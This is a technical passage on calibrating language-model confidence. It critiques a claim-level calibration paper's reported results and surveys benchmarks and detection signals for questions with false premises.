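Abbasli and colleagues compare the procedure with seven baselines. Three need only one model call. They use the average token probability of the answer, the same average after chain-of-thought reasoning, and the confidence the model states in words after such reasoning. Two more apply temperature scaling and Platt scaling to whole-answer probabilities. The stated-confidence baseline comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which also used TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

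HalluMeasure (Akbar et al., 2024) is the method most similar to the claim-level method. It splits an answer into claims and uses a language model to reason about each one before assigning it one of three NLI-style labels, but it has no calibration step. LM vs LM uses one model to cross-examine another about its answer and look for contradictions, which takes about ten model calls.

The paper lists six models but reports no GPT-4 results for the claim-level method, HalluMeasure or LM vs LM, so it tests the claim-level method on only five.

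### Results on TriviaQA

The table gives ECE on the trivia questions. The first three columns of figures are for whole-answer token probabilities, which the paper doesn't report for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Claim-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.232 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.123 |
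| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.142 | 0.126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | – | 0.087 |

The claim-level method's calibration error was one-sixteenth that of temperature scaling on GPT-4o, but about three to four times as high on the other three models. On Llama and Mistral, it was also higher than the error of the uncorrected whole-answer score. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated when it stated its confidence after reasoning, with an ECE of 0.047. Abbasli and colleagues write that their method and the two standard calibrators beat the uncorrected baseline for every model, but their table contradicts this. For example, Platt scaling more than doubled the error on GPT-4o.

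The large gain on GPT-4o also disappears on other measures. The claim-level method had a Brier score of 0.208 and an AUROC of 0.623, while temperature scaling had 0.165 and 0.765. The method's probabilities were therefore less accurate for individual answers and worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On Qwen, by contrast, the method had the higher ECE but a slightly better Brier score (0.198 compared with 0.205) and a better AUROC (0.621 compared with 0.56).

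The figure of 0.006 is also hard to reconcile with the Brier score of 0.208. A calibrated scorer normally does at least as well as a constant score at the base rate $a$, which has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. A Brier score of 0.208 would therefore require GPT-4o to have answered at most about 70% of the questions correctly. Its Platt-scaled scores suggest around 80%. If those scores were nearly constant, subtracting the square of their ECE (0.232) from their Brier score (0.216) would give $a(1-a)\approx0.162$, so $a\approx0.80$. At that accuracy, calibrated scores would have a Brier score of at most about 0.16. The two measures may cover different items, perhaps claims in one case and answers in the other, or one of the figures may be wrong.

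Other results show the same mismatch. For HalluMeasure on DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307, although a well-calibrated scorer's Brier score shouldn't be much above 0.25. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, whose set-up Abbasli and colleagues partly follow, reports an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.45 for one model's verbal confidence. Anyone relying on a very low ECE in these tables should first check the Brier score.

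Even if the reported ECE of 0.006 is correct, it is partly luck. With 1,500 test answers and 80% accuracy, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated scorer an ECE of about 0.008. The same configuration had an ECE of 0.022 on the held-out questions, which is still much better than 0.096. Qwen's ECE instead rose from 0.022 on the held-out questions to 0.126 in the test, so the method's calibration didn't carry over reliably even within one data set.

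### Low error without useful probabilities

With Platt scaling, the ECE values on Llama and Mistral are only 0.013 and 0.010, but the Brier scores are 0.249 and 0.250, practically the same as for a constant score of 0.5. The two models must have answered about half of the questions correctly, and the calibrator gave nearly every answer a probability near 0.5. Like the constant scorer in the first section, it is calibrated but does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

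When Mistral reasoned step by step, its token probabilities gave better confidence estimates than the claim-level method, with no calibrator and only one call per question. They had an ECE of 0.025, an AUROC of 0.702 and an AURC of 0.306, compared with 0.123, 0.619 and 0.389 for the claim-level method.

HalluMeasure had the best AURC on Llama, 0.400, compared with 0.466 for the claim-level method and 0.523 for the raw token probability. Splitting the answer into claims therefore seems to have improved the ranking on Llama, even though it hurt the calibration.

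The table can't show how much of any gain comes from splitting and how much from calibrating, because it has no row for the claim-level method before calibration. It also doesn't specify whether temperature or Platt scaling produced the published scores, and it doesn't include isotonic regression. The paper refers to an experiment that separates the effect of splitting from that of the verifier, but the appendices it cites contain only the costs and the choice of $\alpha$.

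### The reported failure on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA the claim-level method did worse than temperature scaling on all four models that allow a comparison.

| Model | Temperature scaling | Claim-level method | HalluMeasure | LM vs LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.118 | 0.412 | 0.997 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.154 | 0.506 | 0.989 | 0.506 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.057 | 0.376 | 0.475 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.066 | 0.419 | 0.983 | 0.267 |
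| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.066 | 0.584 | 0.066 |

Abbasli and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's figure of 0.412 to a "consensus failure", in which GPT-4o makes fluent but systematically wrong claims, all its sampled answers agree on them, and the procedure passes on the mistaken confidence. They credit LM vs LM's low error on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to its active search for contradictions, and conclude that questions with false premises need such a check or an outside source.

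This can happen, as it did with the trivia errors that every sample repeated, but it is a poor explanation for the ECE of 0.412. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, $\alpha$ was 0, so agreement between samples had no weight in the score. ECE also doesn't show the direction of an error, so the method could equally have given low scores to answers labelled correct.

### What the other columns imply

The table contains enough to work out the direction. The paper doesn't make the following calculation, which uses only its printed figures.

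Suppose that only one of $n$ answers is labelled wrong, and that it stands at position $r$ when the answers are sorted from most to least confident. The error rate among the first $k$ answers is zero until $k$ reaches $r$, and $1/k$ from then on. AURC is the average of these rates:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\approx\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{n}{r}$$

AUROC is the share of correct answers ranked above the wrong one, which is about $r/n$. Therefore

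$$\mathrm{AURC}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\mathrm{AUROC})}{n}.$$

With $n=408$, half of TruthfulQA, this predicts one column of the table from another. The last column is explained below.

| Claim-level method on | AUROC | Predicted AURC | Printed AURC | 1 − ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.370 | 0.0024 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.181 | 0.0042 | 0.004 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.0046 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
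| Mistral-7B | 0.278 | 0.0031 | 0.003 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.333 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.934 |

The first four predictions match the printed values to the last digit. The predictions for LM vs LM on Llama and for Llama's token probabilities, both raw and after either kind of scaling, also match exactly.

The result holds even if the number of answers isn't exactly 408. When errors are rare, their share can't be much larger than AURC divided by $\ln(1/\mathrm{AUROC})$. Allowing for rounding, errors make up at most 0.3% of the items in each of the first four rows, whether the items are answers or claims. If 41% of GPT-4o's answers had been errors, an AUROC of 0.370 would have produced an AURC above 0.3 instead of 0.002.

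Three rows don't fit. For Llama's token probabilities after step-by-step reasoning, the formula predicts 0.0014 and the paper prints 0.006. For HalluMeasure on Llama, the figures are 0.0016 and 0.007. Up to four wrong answers would be compatible with the printed value in each case, and HalluMeasure's many tied scores also make its AURC depend on how the program orders the ties. DeepSeek-R1 misses in the other direction, because its AURC is too low for even one error in 408. Ties could explain that as well, or a test on all 817 questions, for which the formula gives 0.0013. (Llama's verbal confidence is a near miss, at 0.0045 compared with a printed 0.005.)

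If practically every answer is labelled correct, accuracy is 1 in every bin and ECE is 1 minus the mean confidence. The last column of the table is then the mean confidence. For GPT-4o it was 0.588, so the method was underconfident by 0.412 relative to the labels.

The Brier scores are consistent with this. When every label is 1, the Brier score is the mean of $(1-p)^2$ and ECE is the mean of $1-p$, so the Brier score can't be larger than ECE. It is no larger in 41 of the 42 TruthfulQA rows, all but GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, but in only four rows on TriviaQA, where the labels are mixed. Two TruthfulQA rows, HalluMeasure on GPT-4o and LM vs LM on Mistral, have an ECE and Brier score of 0.997 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A method that gives every answer the same extreme score would produce these figures if the labels were the opposite of that score for all but about one answer in 400.

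The Brier scores alone would fit equally well if nearly every answer were labelled *wrong*. AURC rules that out if it measures errors. However, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025), a survey that contains most of the same baseline results, gives the formula for AURC with accuracy where the error rate should be. If the program really averaged accuracy, a value of 0.002 would mean that almost every answer was wrong. But GPT-4o would then have done far worse on trivia than Llama, with an AURC of 0.154 compared with 0.466. The TruthfulQA figures wouldn't fit either, because with one correct answer in 408, average accuracy would be about 0.001 for GPT-4o and 0.0005 or less for Llama and Qwen, well below the printed values.

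Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-4o's token probabilities from 0.277 to 0.118 by raising mean confidence from 0.723 to 0.882. In their survey, Abbasli and colleagues credit temperature scaling with a large improvement on TruthfulQA, where they expect models to be uncertain about false premises, but the scores became more certain. LM vs LM did well on GPT-4o because it accepted most answers, with a mean score of 0.888, and badly on Mistral because it accepted almost none. With only one error, there was hardly anything to rank, so the low AURC values don't support the paper's suggestion that ranking was easy. An AUROC of 0.370 means only that 37% of the other answers scored higher than the wrong one.

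### The missing labelling rule

The almost perfect accuracy is hard to believe, because it would mean that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right on more than 99% of the questions, compared with 94% for the person in the original study. More likely, the labels were too lenient or the program assigned them incorrectly. If so, the table doesn't measure how often the answers were true, and we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o was confidently wrong about these questions or unnecessarily doubtful.

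Abbasli and colleagues don't state how they labelled answers. Their survey mentions two criteria, an exact match with the reference answer and a BLEU threshold of 0.3. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference. The BLEU threshold alone can't have produced the labels. Llama's average BLEU score on TruthfulQA was 0.190, so at most 63% of its answers could have reached 0.3. On TriviaQA the average was 0.041, so at most 14% could have reached it, but judging by the Platt-scaled scores, about half were labelled correct.

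Measures of shared words can work on short answers. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) used a similar measure, ROUGE-L. A person checked the labels of 600 questions from each of three data sets, including TriviaQA, and found at least 89% of them right in each set. TruthfulQA is harder to label this way because a true and a false answer may differ by a single word, as in "Coughing can stop a heart attack" and "Coughing can't stop a heart attack". A program that accepted a match with any reference answer, true or false, would label nearly everything correct, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

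The Platt scaling results point to a second fault. ECE on TruthfulQA is between 0.352 and 0.366 for Llama, Qwen, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which implies a mean confidence of about 0.64. If almost all the fitting labels were "correct", the calibrator would give nearly every answer a probability close to 1, and ECE would be close to zero. If almost all were "wrong", the probabilities would be close to 0 and ECE would again be small. So either the fit failed or the fitting labels differed greatly from the test labels.

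The survey, last revised in July 2026, repeats the TruthfulQA baselines without correcting them. It adds GPT-5.2, whose verbal confidence shows the same pattern, with a Brier score below ECE on TruthfulQA (0.063 and 0.156) and above it on TriviaQA (0.236 and 0.201). Neither paper's results tables include accuracy, which would settle the question. Without it, evidence that confidence fails on false premises has to come from other experiments.

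## Why confidence fails on false-premise questions

The TruthfulQA labels are too doubtful to show how confidence behaves when a question assumes something false. Better evidence comes from test sets made for this purpose, and from a July 2026 study that compared several confidence signals on real users' questions.

### The test sets and what counts as success

Some test sets consist of questions that people actually asked. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses questions from online forums, 25% of which were found to contain a false presupposition. The data set includes these presuppositions and their corrections, and a system succeeds if it both finds and corrects them. The first systems found presuppositions moderately well but struggled to judge whether they were true, largely because they failed to retrieve the relevant evidence. (QA)² (2023) takes its questions from search engine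 queries.

Other test sets use constructed questions. Syn-QA² (2024) starts from facts in the database Wikidata and replaces one name to produce pairs of sound and false-premise questions with nearly the same wording. "When did the canal between the Danube and the Main open?" could become "When did the canal between the Danube and the Volga open?", although no such canal exists. MultiHoax (2025) puts the false assumption in a question that takes several steps to answer, such as "Which sea does the river that flows through Vienna and Paris empty into?" (a made-up example). No answer to such a question can be correct, so a model succeeds only by rejecting the assumption.

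FalseQA (2023) also requires models to reject the premise. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) gives "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" as an example of a false-premise question. Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so the premise is false only if "composed of" means "made only of". Whether a question has a false premise can therefore depend on how the reader interprets one phrase.

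*Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 questions about cancer that language models generated and experts checked. Each question has a false presupposition, and no model corrected it more than 30% of the time. The best models in that test, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the questions were adversarial, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current models fail in ordinary use.

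Questions about invented things are a special case because they presuppose only that the thing exists. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names into new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept 62,411 that never appear in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A model succeeds if it declines to answer a question about one of these. But when Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model declined, they found that 11 contained false information about related things.

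A question can also lack a known answer without presupposing anything false, as some philosophical questions do. The right response is then to admit uncertainty rather than correct a premise. SelfAware (2023) contains many such questions. Du and Hu warn against treating all these kinds of question as one, because they differ in what makes an answer wrong and in how researchers construct them.

Tests also differ in what they count as success. *Cancer-Myth* requires a correction, while *PhantomBench* accepts "I don't know". *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* scores answers from 1, for ignoring or reinforcing the false premise, to 5, for identifying it and explaining why it is false.

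Some tests don't count accepting a false premise as an error. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed images to 20 models and repeatedly misdescribed something in them, for example by calling a train a bus. The models corrected about 56% of false identities, 41% of false attributes and 15% of false locations. The researchers don't count the remaining replies as wrong, because a model can often answer the user's main question about the train even if the user calls it a bus.

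### How often current models accept a false premise

Recent models still miss many false premises. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 faulty requests for recommendations, each with information about the user and the available items. In one request, the user asks for a book in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. GPT-5.5 detected the fault in 59.6% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 58.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60.0%.

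These figures don't measure false premises alone, since the faults also include missing information and requests the system shouldn't fulfil. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests, which may have affected their own results. When a model detected a fault, it usually identified the cause correctly, which suggests that detection is the main difficulty.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7%. Anthropic had made this test harder than earlier versions, so the figures can't be used to measure progress since previous system cards.

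The strength of the presupposition matters too. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims when averaged over all five queries, and 37% to 70% with the strongest. The average includes neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so it probably understates how often models fail on queries with presuppositions.

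Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it also made the models take a side more often, so when they were wrong, they were more likely to endorse the false claim than to give a balanced reply. The test used models in use in December 2025, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A much smaller model also often accepts false premises. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. The model answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined to answer or challenged the premise in the other 30.9%. With a sample of this size, the true rate of confident answers could be anywhere from 60% to 77%.

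These two shares add up to 100%, so every time the model answered, it stated a confidence of at least 80. A rule that showed only answers with a confidence of 80 or more would have blocked none of them. The model wrongly declined 0.7% of the 150 sound questions.

Small size doesn't explain the result. On the same 110 questions, the rate was 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B. The researchers ran these three models through a different service, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not differences of more than 40 points.

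### One question, step by step

A model might answer the question about the canal between the Danube and the Volga with "It opened in 1952." This is a natural mistake, because the Volga-Don Canal did open that year.

The extractor may turn the answer into the single claim "The canal between the Danube and the Volga opened in 1952", so the canal's existence never gets its own score (see the section on splitting answers).

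Next, the program samples ten more answers to the same question, all of which start from the same false premise. If nine of them also give the date as 1952, the claim gets a consistency score of 0.9, even though none of the nine provides independent evidence that the canal exists. As with the unanimous errors on trivia questions, more samples would help only if some of them did not repeat the mistake.

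Methods that turn the claim into a question don't solve the problem, because the natural question is the original one, "When did the canal between the Danube and the Volga open?", which still contains the false premise.

The program can also ask the model directly whether the claim is true. The model may then judge whether 1952 is the right date for the canal and never consider whether there is one. If $c$ is the claim and $h$ is the premise that the canal exists, the claim can be true only if the premise is, so

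$$P(c)=P(h)\,P(c\mid h).$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the date, assuming the canal exists, but would assign only a 5% probability to the canal existing if asked. The claim's probability should then be $0.05\times0.9=0.045$. If the stated confidence assumes the premise is true, the user sees 0.9 instead.

*PhantomBench* shows that models can respond very differently to the same invented term depending on the question. The table gives the share of invented terms for which a model failed to decline. The first column of figures covers questions about whether the term exists, and the others cover questions about what it means, or when or where it originated.

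| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS accepted only 4% of the terms when asked whether they existed, yet it gave a place of origin for 73% of them. So for many terms, the model answered the direct question sensibly but invented an answer to the question that presupposed existence. The pattern has exceptions. Llama did better on dates than on existence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 29% of the time on both existence and meaning for invented names of events and works.

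A model's confidence in a claim can also rise just because someone has suggested it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asked Qwen3-8B separately about different possible answers to each of 1,000 questions, then added up the P(True) values for each question. The total, which shouldn't exceed 1 if only one answer can be right, tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. This suggests that asking a model to confirm a claim is least informative where the model knows least, although the experiment did not test false premises.

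After these steps, the claim about the canal reaches the calibrator with a score of 0.9. If earlier claims with that score were right 90% of the time, the calibrator leaves the score unchanged, and the reader sees a false statement labeled with 90% confidence.

Sampling doesn't always fail, because answers can share a false premise and still disagree. Pandey and colleagues had the on-device model answer each question several times and withheld the answer when the replies differed. This lowered the rate of confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%. (The 75% differs from the 69.1% above, presumably because the figures come from different runs or sets of questions.) If a question asks about something that doesn't exist, the model may invent a different detail each time. Agreement is more likely when the false premise is close to a real fact, as with the canal that opened in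 1952, or repeats a popular misconception. The score also falls if even one sample challenges the premise, so sampling should help most with models that sometimes notice the problem.

Labeling can also hide the failure. A fact-checker may find no source that mentions the canal between the Danube and the Volga, and label the claim undecided. If the analyst then excludes undecided claims, this one will be missing from both the fitting data and the test data. When an answer relies on a false premise without stating it, as in the earlier example of Europe's busiest waterway, all its claims can be true, so no measure of claim-level calibration will detect the error.

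### Why no function of the score can repair this

Suppose that claims with a score of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time on sound questions but only 30% of the time on false-premise questions. These figures are invented. Suppose also that 13% of the claims come from false-premise questions, which is the share of such questions in a small sample of chatbot conversations. Overall accuracy at this score is then

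$$0.87\times0.90+0.13\times0.30=0.822.$$

The average gap between confidence and accuracy is only $0.900-0.822=0.078$, which compares well with most of the raw scores in earlier sections, but the gap on the false-premise questions alone is 0.60.

A post-hoc calibrator's only input is the score, so it must assign the same probability to every claim scored 0.9. Whatever that probability is, the gap on false-premise questions will be 0.60 higher than on sound ones. The table shows the gaps for four possible probabilities, with positive values for overconfidence and negative values for underconfidence.

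| Probability given to a score of 0.9 | Gap on sound questions | Gap on false-premise questions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.078 |
| 0.822 | −0.078 | 0.522 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.222 |
| 0.30 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.522 |

No choice can bring both gaps below 0.30 in size. This limit applies to temperature scaling, Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, and more labelled data doesn't change it. A conformal filter that uses only this score has the same limit, because it must keep or remove all claims scored 0.9 together.

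The second row shows the result of refitting on data with the right share of false-premise questions. The probability is now correct on average, but the gap on false-premise questions has shrunk only from 0.60 to 0.522, and the probabilities for sound questions are now too low. An analyst who checks only ECE would miss both errors.

Refitting lowers the Brier score only from 0.152 to 0.146. The score would fall to 0.106 if the calibrator could use 0.9 for sound questions and 0.3 for false-premise ones, so refitting achieves only 13% of the possible improvement. In this example, that proportion always equals the share of claims from false-premise questions.

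This can also lead to poor decisions about which claims to check. Suppose a false claim costs the reader $30 and a check costs $4, so checking is worthwhile when the probability that a claim is true is below 0.867. At a probability of 0.90, the reader checks nothing and loses $5.34 per claim on average. After refitting, the probability is 0.822, so the reader checks everything for $4 per claim. Checking only the claims from false-premise questions would reduce the average cost to $3.13, but the reader can't identify those claims from the score.

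Fitting the calibrator on a benchmark can make calibration worse for ordinary users. If half of the benchmark's questions have false premises, the calibrator learns to map a confidence of 0.9 to 0.60, as in the third row. In real use, with 13% false-premise questions, its probabilities would be 22 percentage points too low on average.

The argument assumes that sound and false-premise questions produce the same scores. If claims from false-premise questions usually scored 0.5 and the others 0.9, the calibrator could learn to distrust 0.5, and refitting would work well. More generally, if $\pi_s$ is the share of claims with score $s$ that come from false-premise questions, the best a calibrator can do is to output

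$$P(z=1\mid s)=(1-\pi_s)\,a_{\text{sound}}(s)+\pi_s\,a_{\text{false}}(s),$$

where $a_{\text{sound}}$ and $a_{\text{false}}$ are the accuracies at that score for the two kinds of question. Refitting can correct a large part of the error only if $\pi_s$ changes a lot with $s$. Whether it does depends on how well confidence separates the two kinds of question, which is something an experiment can measure.

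### How well confidence detects false premises

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured this with 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE. All come from the same Reddit forum and neighbouring periods, so the two groups differ less in topic and style than in most constructed sets. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered each question once.

Wagner tested several signals. Answer confidence is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from asking the model whether it can answer the question correctly. P(True) comes from asking it whether its answer is correct. In a direct premise check, the model judges whether the question's assumptions are sound.

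The remaining signals use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the question. A readout is a simple classifier, trained on labelled questions, that predicts from these numbers whether the premise is false. One version is a logistic regression. The other averages the hidden states for sound questions and for false-premise questions separately, then scores a new question by where its hidden state falls along the line between the two averages.

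As a control, Wagner also trained a classifier only on the questions' word counts. Any signal that does no better than this classifier may be detecting only a difference in vocabulary. The table gives AUROC, which here is the probability that a random sound question scores above a random false-premise one.

| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
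| Answer confidence | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Direct premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Word counts | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Hidden states, averages | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Answer confidence performed close to chance. If half of the questions served as the test set, chance alone would move an AUROC of 0.50 by about 0.05 in either direction, and all but one of the values in the first row fall within that range. The exception, 0.58, is no better than counting words, and P(True) did no better than word counts on any model. Wagner also trained a classifier on two measures of answer confidence together, and it also scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so a bad cut-off doesn't explain the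 weakness.

Asking directly about the premise helped four of the five models, but not much. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to the premises of sound questions and 0.84 to those of false-premise questions, so it usually approved both. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly every question and scored below chance. An analyst could still use the difference in scores, but it is too small to determine whether a particular question has a false premise.

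The hidden states contained more information than any of the model's outputs. Even so, a readout with an AUROC of 0.78 wrongly ranks a false-premise question as sounder than a valid one in about 22% of such pairs. The readouts also require labelled questions and access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

These numbers depend heavily on the test set. On SelfAware, hidden-state readouts reached 0.97 to 0.99, but word counts alone reached 0.87 because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. The high readout scores may therefore partly reflect vocabulary rather than knowledge of which questions have an answer. The gap between 0.99 on SelfAware and 0.78 on CREPE is a good reason to distrust results from constructed questions without a word-count control.

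### When the model hesitates

Answer confidence can detect some false premises. Wagner also asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about real and invented countries, using the same templates for both, and the model's confidence separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner suggests that when the model identifies a name as fictional, it spreads its probability over more possible answers, which lowers its confidence. On CREPE its probability does not spread out in this way, so its confidence does not help detect the false premises.

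The failure therefore depends on how easily the model can produce a fluent answer, not on the false premise itself. An unfamiliar country name stands out as odd in a question, but "canal", "Danube" and "Volga" are all familiar words, and the model's training data includes a great deal of text about canals and rivers.

This single result is weak evidence that the method works for invented or obscure things in general. In another test, Wagner used fixed wording for questions about capitals, languages and currencies, and changed only the entity. The model's outputs detected unknown entities with an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.55, while internal signals reached 0.80 to 1.00. *PhantomBench* also shows that models often describe invented terms, although Jung and Gonen didn't measure confidence.

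### What Wagner's results leave open

The models are small by current standards, and Wagner ran the three largest at reduced numerical precision. Larger models may judge their questions better, and Wagner makes no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

The models' low accuracy may also make confidence look worse than it would for a stronger model. On SelfAware, Gemma 2 2B answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly. Measured in standard deviations, its average confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. The average over all answerable questions was therefore about $0.28\times0.77-0.72\times0.23=0.05$, close to the −0.05 for unanswerable questions. With 90% accuracy and the same confidence in each group, that average would have been 0.67, and confidence would have separated answerable from unanswerable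 questions much better.

Confidence fails on SelfAware partly because wrong answers lower the average confidence on answerable questions. The same could be true on CREPE, but its long answers have no correctness labels, so nobody can repeat the calculation there. The failure could also be worse in stronger models, if they answer false-premise questions more fluently.

Wagner scored whole answers, not individual claims. A false presupposition might affect only two of an answer's 25 claims, and those two might score low even if the average doesn't. The test also left out sampling, which ranked claims best in long answers and helped with the on-device model. The results show that several simple signals carry almost no information about false premises in small models. A claim-level procedure built on those signals would probably fail too, but Wagner didn't fit or test a claim-level calibrator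 on CREPE.

The CREPE labels are somewhat uncertain because people can disagree about what a question presupposes. This limits the AUROC that any signal can reach, so the AUROC of 0.78 may somewhat understate the information in the hidden states.

### Recognition without refusal

If a model's hidden states distinguish false-premise questions better than its answers do, the model may detect a problem internally and answer anyway. Du and Hu studied this with tasks that break a formal rule. In one prompt, the model is asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and it may simply answer 0.

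Du and Hu compared the hidden states for solvable and impossible tasks in 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction in those states separated the two kinds of task, with an average AUROC of 0.94, before the model had produced any text. This direction was almost unrelated to the one that earlier research had linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular ones.

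Du and Hu also changed the hidden states of four of the models while they were writing. Pushing these states along the "impossible" direction made the models treat solvable tasks as invalid more often, and pushing the other way made them accept impossible ones. In the strongest cases, behaviour changed 33 to 52 percentage points more often than with a push in a random direction. The signal seems to influence behaviour, but results varied a lot between models. Only Mistral-7B showed a strong effect in both directions for both mathematics and code. Language models assigned most of the labels, and a researcher checked only the uncertain cases.

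These experiments explain how a model could recognise an impossible task and still answer it, but they don't establish the same for false premises. Du and Hu used FalseQA only to test whether a detector built on impossible tasks would also recognise false-premise questions, and didn't try to change the answers to those questions. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 depending on the model and data. A false premise usually contradicts a fact about the world, which a model may never have learned, whereas a formal rule such as "don't divide by zero" appears throughout its training data.

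Reasoning traces give a more direct hint of why confidence fails. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in most of those it then made small errors while gathering evidence and reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of cases, the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts.

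The usual rule of extracting claims only from the final answer discards such doubts. The rule still makes sense for choosing which claims to score, but a program could search the trace separately for expressions of doubt about the premise. The 240 cases don't show how well this would work, because all of them were failures. If such doubts are just as common before correct answers to sound questions, searching the trace would detect false premises no better than the confidence scores do.

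## Checking the question's premises

A calibrator that uses only a claim's score can't correct confident answers to false-premise questions, so the system needs other information, most obviously from the question. In a premise check, a program extracts the question's presuppositions and compares each one with evidence. The model then answers the question, corrects it or abstains.

Take the earlier question "Why did the 1992 canal make the Danube Europe's busiest inland waterway?", which a model can answer with nothing but true claims. A language model first lists what the question assumes. Some prompts make this easier by having the model rewrite the question as a statement, here "The 1992 canal made the Danube Europe's busiest inland waterway." The list might be:

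1. A canal connected to the Danube opened in 1992.
2. The Danube is Europe's busiest inland waterway.
3. The canal is the reason.

A search supports the first presupposition. Freight figures contradict the second, because they show that the Rhine carries more than the Danube. The third can't be true if the second is false, so the program doesn't need to check it. The model then replies that the Rhine is the busiest waterway and explains how the 1992 canal affected shipping on the Danube. The claims in this reply are scored as usual.

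If the evidence had supported all three presuppositions, the model would have answered the question. Sometimes the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a presupposition. For example, if a user asks why barge traffic at Vienna fell last week, a search may find no traffic figures. The model can then abstain, or tell the user that it couldn't confirm the drop and explain what usually causes one.

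The check is also useful for claim-level confidence if it produces a probability that the premise is true. The system can then multiply this probability by a claim's score, if that score was computed assuming the premise, as in the previous section's canal example. A calibrator can also take the probability as a second input, so that it can treat claims with the same score differently when their premises are not equally likely to be true.

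Each extra premise checked raises the chance of a false alarm. If a checker accepts 76% of true premises and its errors are independent, three true premises will all pass only 44% of the time. The extractor should therefore list only the premises that matter for the answer.

### Cross-examination by a second model

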